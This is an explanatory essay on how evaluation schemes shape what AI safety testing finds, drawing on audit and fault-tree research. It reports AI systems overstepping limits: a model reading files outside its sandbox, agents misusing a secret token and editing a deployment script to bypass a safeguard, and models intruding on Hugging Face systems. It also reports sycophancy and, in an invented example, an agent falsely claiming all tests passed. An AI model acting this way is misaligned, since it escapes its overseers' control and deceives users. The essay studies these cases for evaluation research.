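# How checklists, taxonomies and case libraries shape what AI safety evaluations find

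## What are the ways to organise a safety evaluation?

An AI safety evaluation is an attempt to find out, usually before release, how an AI system could cause harm. Developers, government institutes and outside firms all carry out these evaluations. They can't test everything, because a language model accepts any text as input, and many models now also browse the web, write software and operate computers. Evaluators therefore need an organising scheme to determine where they look and what counts as a finding. The scheme may be a checklist (a fixed list of items to check and mark off), a taxonomy (a set of categories meant to divide up the possible failures) or a case library (a collection of particular incidents or scenarios).

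The choice of scheme matters because a scheme can leave harms out. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) points out that standard benchmarks measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a set of harms that developers fixed in advance. An attacker working within that set, whether human or automated, will not find harms outside it. For example, Gaikwad found that prompts in other languages brought out harms that English benchmarks missed in a current open-weight model, which anybody can download. Coverage is the usual term for how much of the range of possible failures an evaluation has examined.

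### Three kinds of evaluation

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network. Evaluators use it to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or change its plans. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the Astra model meets this threshold, and the company encrypted its copies of the model, isolated it more strictly and monitored its use of tools even internally.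 Evaluators can use automated tests, expert attackers or human uplift trials, the three methods that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists for misuse. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a guide to terms from an industry body, notes that evaluators who want to find a model's upper limit generally test it before the developer adds guardrails.

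A misalignment audit investigates whether a model tends to act against what its developers or users intend. This tendency is separate from ability, since a model may be able to delete a customer's database but never do it, and a model with mediocre hacking skills may still lie about its work every day. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of auditing as a search for hidden or unintended behaviours. Developers use the result to decide whether to deploy a model and how closely to watch it afterwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had left the company less certain. The word "audit" is used somewhat loosely here. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) defines auditing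 as a structured check of behaviour against predefined standards, as in a financial audit, but a misalignment auditor often has no such standard for the fault that matters and does not know beforehand what it will look like.

In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail in order to learn how it fails. They may write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, or prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or email that the model will read while doing a task for someone else. The findings help the developer decide which weaknesses to fix before release and whether the rest are acceptable. Red teaming is a method, whereas capability evaluations and misalignment audits are defined by the question they answer, so a single exercise can fall into two of these categories. For example, experts who red-team a model for its knowledge of pathogens are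 also doing a dangerous capability evaluation.

### What each scheme supplies, and when the evaluator can stop

Any of these evaluations can use any of the schemes. The schemes differ in how much of the thinking someone has done before the evaluator starts.

An evaluator using a checklist runs each check in turn, marks it off, and can stop after the last one. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice to aerospace, where designers use checklists to keep track of important questions, edge cases and failures. A fixed benchmark works in much the same way, since its makers choose the questions and the passing answers before anyone tests the model.

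A taxonomy supplies categories, and the evaluator has to invent the tests for each one. For the category "data exfiltration" (sending data where it should not go), one tester might plant a hidden instruction in an email, and another might ask for help with a script that happens to print passwords. The evaluator can stop once every category has enough tests, but someone has to judge how many are enough, because more tests could always be written.

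A case library supplies examples that the evaluator can replay, vary or reason from. Gray Swan, a firm that runs public red-teaming competitions, built one from its contestants' attacks. According to Anthropic, the firm removed duplicates, selected 1,804 attacks that transferred well from one model to another, and runs them against new models. An evaluator who only replays cases is finished after the last one, but one who varies them can keep going and usually stops when the budget runs out.

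Open-ended exploration is a search for failures with no prescribed list, categories or cases, and it is the baseline against which the other methods are compared. In the experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI investigator questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and must then offer ten guesses at what is wrong with the model. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-teaming exercises today stop as soon as harmful content appears, so they do not show whether a user could have done anything with that content. Some developers do not promise open-ended exploration. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, gave one policy zero for open-ended red teaming. The policy did provide for red teaming by human experts, but only after a model had passed a capability threshold,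 and without the stated aim of finding unknown risks.

Meeting a stopping rule of any of these kinds ends the evaluation but does not show that the model is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that the worst behaviour evaluators find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

### Where evaluators look and what they record

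A scheme influences which situations evaluators examine and determines which of their observations count as findings. These two roles are easy to confuse, and one evaluation can use a different scheme for each.

Anthropic's automated audit, for example, uses cases to decide what to test and categories to record the results. An investigator model takes about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand, and plays them out with the model under test in about 4,100 sessions. A separate judge model then scores every transcript on the same several dozen dimensions, so even a conversation about somebody's personal finances gets scores for political propaganda and harmful sexual content. The absolute scores therefore partly reflect the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic treats them as useful mainly for comparing models.

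The way an evaluation records its results can greatly change how many findings it reports. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had GPT-6 Astra produce a new final turn for each. A monitor labelled the results with a category of misalignment and a severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. There were 34 flags at severity 3 or above, while flags at severity 1 or 2 appeared on 13.62% of the tasks, or roughly 7,400. The number of findings from the same transcripts therefore differs by a factor of about two hundred, depending on which of these severity ranges is counted. OpenAI had also raised the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11, which changes what its evaluators record but need not change any test.

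Evaluators can also fail to record a behaviour that occurs in their own tests. In one of thousands of trials, one of Anthropic's outside partners noticed Fable 5.1 using a compiler to read files outside its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. The partner then went back and found that the older Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same evaluation, apparently without anyone flagging it.

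Real evaluations usually combine these methods. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes a fixed threshold for cyber capability, a table that sorts failures in simulated office work into seven categories, and a test based on a single incident. In that incident, earlier OpenAI models broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It centred on the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, so OpenAI took a set of such problems, planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test infrastructure, and watched whether the model would attack the infrastructure when it couldn't solve the real problem. Raji and colleagues recommend a different combination, in which checklists are tied to real-world failures and engineers describe what they did, because yes-or-no questions encourage box-ticking.

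### An invented example: a coding agent before release

Suppose a company is about to release a coding agent, a model that reads a software project, edits its files, runs commands and reports back. Four testers have a week to evaluate its safety. The company, agent and plans below are made up, except for two borrowed cases.

With a checklist, the testers start from forty items used for the previous release. For example, they check whether the agent deletes files outside the project folder, uses a password that it comes across in a settings file, or rewrites a failing test instead of the code. Each item has a set task, which the testers run five times and mark pass or fail. They plan to cover items 1 to 10 on the first day, fifty runs in all, and the manager can already say what will be done by Thursday.

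With a taxonomy, the plan is a list of six headings: destroying data, leaking secrets, exceeding permissions, weakening security, misreporting work, and helping a malicious user. The plan does not specify the tests, so the testers divide the headings among themselves and write ten tests for each. The tester assigned "misreporting work" might test whether an agent claims to have run a program it never ran, or whether it fails to mention a file it could not open.

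Testers using a case library start by reading write-ups of earlier cases, such as two taken from what OpenAI published about Astra in simulated Codex tasks. In one, a user asked the agent to look into duplicate notifications, and the agent took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In the other, a safeguard allowed deployments only from the project's main branch, and the agent edited the deployment script to make an exception for itself. The testers rebuild and run both situations, then change details, such as using a different service, having the user say not to touch credentials, or adding a ten-minute deadline.

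Open-ended exploration follows a short plan. Evaluators use the agent for real work all day, try to get it to do something the company would regret, and write down anything odd.

Suppose that on the first afternoon, under any of these plans, the agent fixes a bug and reports that all the project's tests pass, when it has run only two of the nine. A tester working on the checklist item about deleted files correctly marks a pass, because the agent deleted nothing. A tester using the taxonomy can file the false report under a matching heading, even if the task was meant to probe for leaked secrets, as long as the team reads each transcript against all six headings. None of the case library's twelve write-ups resembles the false report, so a tester using the library either ignores it or writes a thirteenth. The explorer records it if they happen to count the tests. The checklist is more reliable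 for the password in the settings file, because it guarantees that someone will test that case by a known date, while the explorer may work all week on projects that contain no password.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Researchers have used several methods to test which scheme finds more problems. Most studies compare two schemes, or one scheme with none, and hardly any test checklists, taxonomies and case libraries on the same model.

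In a controlled experiment on evaluators, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a scheme, give everyone the same material, and count what each group finds. This provides the best evidence that the scheme itself caused the difference in findings. Much of this evidence comes from financial auditors and software testers, though, so how far it applies to AI is a matter of judgement.

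Comparisons of collected attacks are more directly relevant to AI safety evaluations. Researchers gather the prompts that red teamers wrote under different instructions and compare how varied they are and how often they work. These collections can be very large. Casper and colleagues mention a competition that produced over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems. But nobody knows how many ways there were to break those systems, so a comparison can show that one collection is more varied than another, but not how much both left out.

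Planted faults avoid that problem because the researchers know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them further not to confess when asked. They then ran their AI investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools and counted how often it named the right behaviour. But a success rate depends partly on how the fault was planted, because models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. The researchers also had to think of every fault themselves, whereas evaluators most need to find faults that no one has thought of.

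Failures found after release are not artificial in this way. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 missed how sycophantic GPT-4o had become, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. A case like this shows that the evaluators missed something, but it is much harder to tell whether a different scheme would have caught it, because usually nobody had tried one on the same model.

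## Why would the form of a list change what people notice?

People tend to treat a list of possible failures as more complete than it is. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly with fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into branches and then into more specific causes. Like a taxonomy, a fault tree has categories, and it usually ends with a catch-all branch such as "all other problems" for whatever its designer left out.

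### What happens when branches are missing

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), showed people a tree of reasons a car might not start. The full tree had seven branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and all other problems. Participants imagined 100 cases in which a car failed to start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Other participants did the same with a tree that left out three of the branches.

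Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief combined, and 8% to "all other problems". If students whose tree lacked those three branches had noticed the gap, they would have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there. Another group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, put 23% there when it should have put 61%. Most of the missing share went to the branches still on the page. For example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% when the first set of branches was removed.

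Experienced garage mechanics made the same mistake, though a smaller one. When three branches were missing, they raised their estimate for "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have. They knew that cars have ignition systems, but they didn't fully use that knowledge because nothing on the page brought it to mind.

The "should have" figures come from other participants' estimates, though, not from records of real breakdowns. The experiment therefore shows that people who see different lists reach different conclusions about the same cars, but not which group was closer to the truth.

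### Why the catch-all category gets too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- **Availability.** People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and the words "all other problems" bring few examples to mind.
- **Ambiguity.** People may disagree with the designer about where a cause belongs. Someone who sees no ignition branch might file a bad spark plug under "other engine problems", which is a reasonable place for it.
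- **Credibility.** People may assume that whoever drew the tree would not have left out anything important.

To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and watched people come up with causes and sort causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem. Ambiguity made the problem worse wherever the designers could not remove it from the causes or categories. Credibility explained none of the underestimate, even though participants had clear expectations of what a believable tree looks like.

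Evaluators probably need to produce some actual examples of what a taxonomy is missing, because the missing items mostly don't come to mind. A note saying "this taxonomy is incomplete" might fix the problem if people were simply trusting the designer.

In *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) tried this with hospitality managers. The managers also underestimated the catch-all category, but by less when they first came up with further causes themselves.

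The remedy may not work for everyone. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who generated more reasons for a fault gave the catch-all category a lower share than people who generated fewer. Thinking of many reasons felt difficult, and participants apparently took this as a sign that other problems were rare. In later experiments from the same paper, this happened mainly to people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. So an experienced red teamer asked to name failures outside the taxonomy will probably become more realistic about what it omits, but a novice who struggles to fill a long blank list may become more confident in the taxonomy.

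### What happens when one category becomes two

Fischhoff and colleagues also changed how the tree divided the same set of causes. When they split one branch into two, people attributed more of the failures to the causes it covered. The effect depended mainly on how many separate categories people had to judge. Adding detail to the tree without creating new branches made little difference.

Tversky and Koehler built a general theory around results like these in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. In their model, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

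P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when a person reads that description. Naming the parts of A separately tends to increase its total support. Suppose a tester's support for "the agent leaks secrets" is 3 and for "the agent fails in some other way" is 7, which gives a leak a probability of 30%. If the tester instead considers "the agent prints a password in a log" and "the agent sends private files to a stranger", the support might be 2 for one and 2.5 for the other. The total is then 4.5 against 7, and the probability of a leak rises to 39%, although nothing about the agent has changed. Splitting up the alternative has the opposite effect and makes A seem less likely. Tversky and Koehler found that the parts add up to more than the whole, and that the excess is larger when people estimate probabilities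 than when they estimate frequencies.

A simpler habit also contributes. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. With four categories, each starts at 25%. If one is split in two, each of the five categories starts at 20%, so the area that was split now starts at 40%. In five studies, estimates leaned towards equal shares. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Fox and Clemen argue that availability and ambiguity cannot fully account for it, so Russo and Kolzow's explanation is probably right but incomplete.

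*How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) similarly found that the way people grouped options changed how they divided money among beneficiaries.

These results suggest that lopsided taxonomies can skew testing. The invented team testing a coding agent had six headings and wrote ten tests for each, so "misreporting work" got a sixth of the tests. If the taxonomy's designer had split that heading into false claims of success, undisclosed errors and invented results, there would have been eight headings, and misreporting would have got three-eighths of the tests. A designer may have a good reason to divide an area finely, such as greater danger, but areas often have many subcategories only because researchers have studied them for longer. The taxonomy then directs effort towards the failures that people already understand best. Because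 added detail had only a small effect, a partial fix would be to keep the subcategories as notes under a single heading and decide how much testing the heading deserves before anyone reads them.

### When memory and the plan are organised differently

Even a complete list can hinder people if its arrangement doesn't match how they remember past failures. The best evidence comes from financial auditors, who can group errors by audit objective or by transaction cycle. The audit objective describes what went wrong: someone recorded a transaction in the wrong period (a cutoff error), recorded something that should not be there (a validity error), or gave an item the wrong value (a valuation error). The transaction cycle is the part of the business where the error happened, such as sales, purchases or investments. For instance, billing a customer twice is a validity error in the sales cycle.

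Audit plans usually go through the cycles one at a time and consider the objectives within each. *The Structure of Auditors' Knowledge of Financial Statement Errors* (Frederick, Heiman-Hoffman and Libby, 1994), a card-sorting study, found that experienced auditors tend to remember errors by objective first, then by cycle. Auditing students could not sort errors by meaning under either scheme, and instead grouped errors with similar wording.

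Nelson, Libby and Bonner (1995), in *Knowledge Structure and the Estimation of Conditional Probabilities in Audit Planning*, tested whether this mismatch does any harm. Their 47 auditors came from one large firm and had a little over three years' experience on average. The auditors first sorted nine errors, one for each pairing of three objectives with three cycles, into three groups of their own choosing. Thirty-six of them formed groups that matched the objectives more closely than the cycles.

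The auditors then watched the nine errors appear on a screen a total of 49 times, for ten seconds each time. The rarest error appeared once and the most common appeared 16 times, and the researchers randomised which errors were rare and which were common. They told the auditors to treat these errors as their own past experience. Because the researchers had set the frequencies, this experiment had correct answers, unlike the fault tree studies.

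The researchers then randomly assigned each auditor to one of two kinds of question. One kind started from the cycle, as audit plans do: if an error occurred in sales, how likely is it to be a validity error? The other started from the objective: if a validity error occurred, how likely is it to have been in sales? Every auditor answered one question about a rare combination and one about a common one. The average answers were as follows.

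| Question started from | Correct answer 14% | Correct answer 57% |
|---|---|---|
| The objective, as in memory | 41% | 57% |
| The cycle, as in audit plans | 49% | 46% |

Auditors who started from the objective could tell the common combination from the rare one, although they badly overestimated the rare one's frequency, while those who started from the cycle could not. Nelson and colleagues attribute the difference to how much work each question takes. A person who stores all validity errors together can look through them and see how many came from sales. To answer the reverse question, the same person has to go through every objective, pick out the sales errors from each, and compare the totals.

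The mismatch also affected planning. Each auditor divided 100 hours of work among three named categories and an "other" category, and did this three times. The errors they had seen fell into the named categories in a 1:2:4 ratio. Auditors who planned from the objective gave an average of 25 hours to the rarest category, 32 to the middle one and 37 to the most common. Those who planned from the cycle gave the same categories 33, 28 and 31 hours, so their experience had no detectable influence on the plan. Every category's name was on the screen, so reminding people that a category exists is not enough to make them use what they know about it.

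The auditors could sort errors by cycle as accurately as by objective when told to, and they estimated the overall frequency of each equally well. These results count against some other explanations. The statistical evidence is modest, though. It comes from a single experiment on a small sample, and the difference in the probability estimates is significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance. The result for hours is somewhat stronger.

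An AI evaluator could easily be in the same position. Someone who has spent years reading about models that cheat on tests or flatter their users may remember failures by type. If the evaluation plan is arranged by product, with a week each for the coding agent, the browser agent and the chat assistant, that person has to work out which types of failure are common in each product. This is harder than working out which products each type is common in. Nobody in this line of research has tested AI evaluators, so this is a prediction.

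Nelson and colleagues do not recommend rearranging audit plans, because working cycle by cycle helps auditors spot risks that differ between parts of the business. They suggest training auditors to remember errors by cycle, or giving them decision aids that list individual errors as prompts. A case library arranged to match the test plan would be one such aid, because it would show testers the relevant past failures at each step.

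### Judging how likely a failure is, and finding it

Participants in the fault tree studies and in Nelson's experiment estimated how common various failures were, or divided up hours and money. Nobody in the fault tree studies had to diagnose a car, and the auditors in Nelson's experiment did not examine any accounts.

These findings should carry over fairly well to AI evaluation, because evaluators make the same kinds of judgement when they divide up a testing budget, decide that they have covered enough, or tell a company's managers how much risk remains. A team that thinks only 5% of serious failures lie outside its taxonomy will reasonably stop once it has tested every heading, but the fault tree results suggest that such estimates are often far too low. It is somewhat reassuring that mechanics and other experts were less biased than novices. However, the mechanics were judging a machine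 whose faults people had catalogued for decades. AI evaluators have much less experience of how new models fail, so they may be closer to the novices.

The findings apply less well to what happens during a test. A tester who underestimates how often agents lie about their work may still recognise a lie when reading a transcript. Testing also produces feedback, which the participants in these experiments never got. A team that finds serious failures outside its headings can change its plan. But the team can only correct for failures that some test brings out. If it never runs a test in which the agent could leak a password, it will learn nothing about leaks and will keep its low estimate of how often they happen.

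Mehle, in *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, came closer to studying the search itself by asking experts and novices to identify possible causes of a car's malfunction. Both groups had difficulty thinking of all the possible causes and were overconfident that the right one was among those they had thought of. Abandoning lists therefore wouldn't solve the problem, because people who rely on memory also miss causes without noticing. A list can supply causes they would never have thought of, but it can also make them underestimate the causes it omits. Controlled experiments can show which effect is larger, and researchers have run some with financial auditors looking for signs of fraud.

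## What happened when financial auditors were given checklists?

Fraud detection is a useful comparison for AI safety evaluation because serious cases are rare and someone may be hiding them. Auditors rely heavily on documents and explanations from the company they audit, so a manager committing fraud can influence much of the evidence. An AI evaluator has a similar problem if a model misbehaves once in thousands of trials, or if it shows evaluation awareness, which means it recognises a test and may behave differently as a result. The comparison is weaker for ordinary mistakes that nobody is hiding.

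Auditors also have reasons not to look too hard. Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017) argue in *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* that auditors learn over their careers to avoid false alarms. Raising a suspicion means extra work, tension with the client and sometimes a worse performance review, and brings few rewards even when the suspicion is right. Evaluators working close to a model's release date may feel similar pressure.

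Auditors commonly use a list of "red flags", warning signs such as a small group controlling both the management and the board. American auditing standards supply the list. *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness* (Moyes, 2007) reports that it grew from 25 items to 42 when a new standard replaced an old one, and that the new standard sorted the items under three headings. An earlier paper, *Measurement and Combination of Red Flags*, points out that researchers had mostly treated red flags as yes-or-no items, and that the official literature did not explain how to combine the answers into a judgement.

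### Checklists made auditors less suspicious of real frauds

Pincus published an early experiment on red-flag questionnaires in 1989, using one case with fraud and one without. Wood summarises the results in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*. The questionnaire made no significant difference to how auditors rated the honest company. When the company was fraudulent, auditors who used the questionnaire rated the risk of fraud lower than auditors who did not.

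In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) gave 69 auditors a real fraud case pursued by the US securities regulator. Some auditors had a standard risk checklist and others had none. Some had a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of procedures for examining the accounts, and others had to write their own. Auditors with the checklist rated the risk lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard programme planned less effective procedures, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated. They were also no more willing to consult fraud specialists, who might have made up for a weak plan.

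Auditors who correctly saw a higher risk did not design more effective procedures, although they were more inclined to bring in a specialist. An AI evaluation team may likewise suspect that a model is dangerous but not know which test would show it, so it needs a way to bring in someone who does.

Asare and Wright used only a fraudulent company, so their result alone can't show whether the checklist made auditors worse at recognising fraud or just more relaxed about every client. Pincus also used an honest company, and those results suggest the checklist made auditors worse at recognising fraud. If it had just relaxed them, they would have rated the honest company's fraud risk lower too, though that rating may have had less room to fall.

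### Why a list of warning signs can reassure people

Pincus offered two possible explanations. Auditors with the questionnaire may have considered fewer relevant facts, or they may have given equal attention to good, neutral and bad signs while the other auditors concentrated on the bad ones. Plumlee, Tuttle and Moeckel (2002), in *Auditors' memory for documented evidence*, found some support for the second explanation. Auditors who wrote up the evidence themselves included a higher proportion of signs pointing to fraud than auditors who filled in a prepared checklist, but the two groups' risk ratings did not differ.

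Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis provide better evidence in *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors' Ability*. They gave 54 auditors a file of 126 pieces of evidence about a company's controls, the arrangements meant to prevent fraud. The file came from the audit of a real company where someone had stolen assets. One group of auditors recorded evidence that supported their overall conclusion. Another recorded the important good and bad evidence about the controls as a whole, and a third recorded good and bad evidence for each component of the controls, such as the board or the company's personnel policies. All the auditors then rated ten features of the controls. People who had worked on the real audit considered four of these features serious weaknesses.

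| What auditors recorded | Items recorded | Favourable items | Average rating of the four weaknesses (1 = highly likely to be a problem, 10 = highly unlikely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for their conclusion | 21.0 | 7.9 | 3.89 |
| Good and bad evidence overall | 27.9 | 14.6 | 3.94 |
| Good and bad evidence for each component | 51.9 | 33.4 | 5.61 |

The auditors who worked through the components were the most thorough and the least worried. They recorded more unfavourable items than the other groups, about 18 compared with 13, but also so many favourable ones that the unfavourable ones seemed to count for less. Their ratings were also further from those of three expert audit partners. All three groups of auditors rated the company's real strengths about equally, so the component structure specifically weakened their response to problems.

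This is like a taxonomy in which evaluators must write something under every heading. If the invented team testing a coding agent had to list strengths and weaknesses under each of its six headings, it would produce a long, conscientious report that might make one serious failure look minor. A good reviewer can partly correct for this. Agoglia and colleagues had another 54 auditors, mostly managers, review the first group's work. Among those reviewing component-by-component files, the less experienced half rated the weaknesses 5.03 on average, while the more experienced half rated them 3.79, close to the ratings from the other formats.

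Wood tested a related explanation, the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken the influence of relevant ones. A list of red flags describes a typical fraudulent company, so auditors who compare a client with the list may treat every fact that doesn't match as a sign of honesty. Wood asked 140 auditors to rate the fraud risk of an invented textbook publisher from 0 to 9. Half the groups completed a checklist of 19 red flags. Some files contained only relevant facts, and others also included facts that partners and managers had judged irrelevant, such as the company cutting one of its eleven holidays.

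When the publisher had strong warning signs and the file contained only relevant facts, auditors with the checklist gave it an average of 7.00 and those without gave it 6.07. In this case the checklist appears to have made auditors more alert. With irrelevant facts mixed in, the averages were 6.50 with the checklist and 6.60 without it, so the advantage disappeared.

Wood's conclusion that the checklist impaired judgement is too strong. The irrelevant facts lowered ratings in the checklist group, as the theory predicts, but they also raised ratings in the other group, which the theory does not predict and which accounts for part of the contrast. Each group also had only 15 to 20 auditors. A more cautious reading is that red-flag checklists work better on clean files than on cluttered ones. AI safety evaluators mostly work with cluttered material. For example, a coding agent's transcript may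 contain hundreds of harmless commands around the one that matters.

Changing how evaluators express their answers may reduce dilution. Eilifsen et al. found less dilution when auditors expressed the risk of fraud as a frequency rather than a probability (*Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, 2017).

### Problems that the checklist does not cover

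Participants in the fault tree experiments only estimated how common unlisted problems were. *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes* (Seow, 2011) tested whether people could identify such problems. Participants used one of two computerised aids. The more restrictive aid forced them to adapt their way of working to the software, while the other left them more freedom. Those using the more restrictive aid were worse at identifying items that it did not prompt.

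Everyone in Seow's experiment had an aid, so the result does not show that people would do better without one. It does suggest that how much freedom an aid allows matters as well as its content. Evaluators may find fewer unlisted failures with a testing form that makes them complete each item before seeing the next than with the same items on a sheet of paper that they can leave and return to.

A checklist can also affect judgements about matters it doesn't address. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) studied lists that auditors use to check whether a company has disclosed everything that accounting rules require. These lists don't show whether the accounting method behind a disclosure is reasonable. The researchers gave 55 auditors from a large Dutch firm two examples of aggressive accounting. In one, a company wrote down the value of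 a patent to build a hidden reserve, and in the other it recorded income from a construction contract early. About half of the auditors completed a disclosure checklist for each example before rating how acceptable the accounting method was.

On an eleven-point scale, auditors who had completed the checklist gave the patent accounting an average rating of 6.22, and the others gave it 4.21. For the construction contract, the averages were 5.78 and 4.21. The researchers had made the examples ambiguous, so there was no correct rating. But the checklist held no information about whether the methods were acceptable, so it gave auditors no good reason to be more lenient.

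Completing the checklist may have been enough to make the auditors less critical. Apparently they were not reassured by a perfect score, because they marked an average of between two and three items per list as missing, even though every relevant disclosure was present. The number of items they marked as missing was also unrelated to their ratings.

The effect also depended on who had hired the auditors. Auditors hired by the company's management were the strictest group without a checklist and the most lenient group with one. The checklist made less difference when an independent committee had hired them. The researchers suggest that auditors can use a completed checklist to justify the conclusion their client would prefer.

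This should worry AI evaluators who work for the developer of the model they are testing. Suppose an outside reviewer checks whether a developer has reported a biological weapons test, a cyber test and a deception test. The reviewer may become more willing to accept the tests themselves, even if the deception test consisted of asking the model whether it was honest.

### Starting from last year's answers

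Organisations often reuse last year's audit checklist, including the answers, and ask staff to update it. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, tested how this affects the results. They asked 111 junior auditors to read about a client's current situation and rate 19 risks from 1 to 5. Fourteen of the risks had risen or fallen since the previous year and five had stayed the same. Some auditors received a form with last year's ratings and evidence filled in, and others received a blank form with last year's work in a separate file.

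Half of the auditors also received an instruction from their supposed employer to concentrate on whether each risk had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and not to worry about the exact number. The reasons given were that catching an increase makes the audit more likely to find errors, and catching a decrease saves work. The table shows how many risks each group rated correctly on average, counting any change in the right direction as correct.

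| Form | Of 14 changed risks | Of 5 unchanged risks |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Prefilled | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Blank, with the instruction | 10.11 | 3.89 |
| Prefilled, with the instruction | 9.26 | 4.48 |

Without the instruction, auditors with prefilled forms missed nearly half of the changes. They did better on the unchanged risks, where the prefilled answer was correct. At these accuracy rates, a blank form produces more correct ratings overall only if more than about three-fifths of the risks have changed. But that total counts all errors equally, and failing to notice that a risk has risen is usually worse than investigating one that has not.

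The instruction recovered most of the loss. According to Bonner and Majors, people keep an existing answer because they think their employer approves of it, they expect to regret a mistake less if they changed nothing, and changing it takes more thought. Earlier reminders not to rely on previous audits had failed. The new instruction gave auditors a simpler task and a reason to do it, but the evidence that it helped the prefilled group more than the blank group is marginal.

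Suppose the forty-item checklist for the invented coding agent also shows that the previous version passed 38 items. The testers may then accept weak evidence that the new version passes too. They could avoid this by recording the new results before looking at the old ones, and then explaining any differences.

### A higher rating is not always a better one

If checklists can make auditors too relaxed, a different scheme might make them more careful. The official red flags follow the fraud triangle, which explains fraud by pressure, opportunity and rationalisation (the excuses people make to themselves). The fraud diamond adds capability, the skills and traits someone needs to exploit an opportunity. *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors' fraud risk judgments* (2015) describes an experiment in which 89 auditors used one of these models to assess a company whose chief executive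 posed either a low or a high risk. Auditors using the diamond gave significantly higher risk ratings.

The fourth category may have helped auditors notice a danger that the triangle omits. But splitting a category in two also raised estimates in the fault tree experiments, so auditors might have given higher ratings after seeing any plausible fourth heading. A scheme that raises every rating makes auditors more cautious, but it does not help them tell honest companies from dishonest ones. To test whether a scheme helps with that, researchers need both kinds of company and must already know which are honest.

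Hobson and colleagues recruited 31 auditors with an average of 24 years' experience. Each auditor judged excerpts from four companies' calls with financial analysts, drawn from a pool of ten companies. Five of the ten had accounts that were later linked to fraud, an investigation or a lawsuit, and the other five did not. The researchers also told some auditors that people who say things they know to be untrue often feel uncomfortable, and that this discomfort can help reveal deception.

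Without the cue, auditors identified 43% of the fraudulent companies, no better than chance. With it, they identified 70%. They also became better at marking the sentences about the fraud, so they had gained more than a vague suspicion. Their accuracy on honest companies was 83% without the cue and 72% with it, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small experiment.

If that difference is real, it would matter a great deal outside the laboratory. The auditors knew that about half of the companies in the experiment were fraudulent. If only 10 companies in 1,000 were fraudulent and accuracy stayed the same, the cue would raise the number of frauds caught from about 4 to 7, and the number of honest companies under suspicion from about 170 to 280. That may be worthwhile if checking the suspected companies again takes little effort. AI evaluators searching for rare misbehaviour face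 the same trade-off, and they need to know how many false alarms a scheme produces to decide whether it is an improvement.

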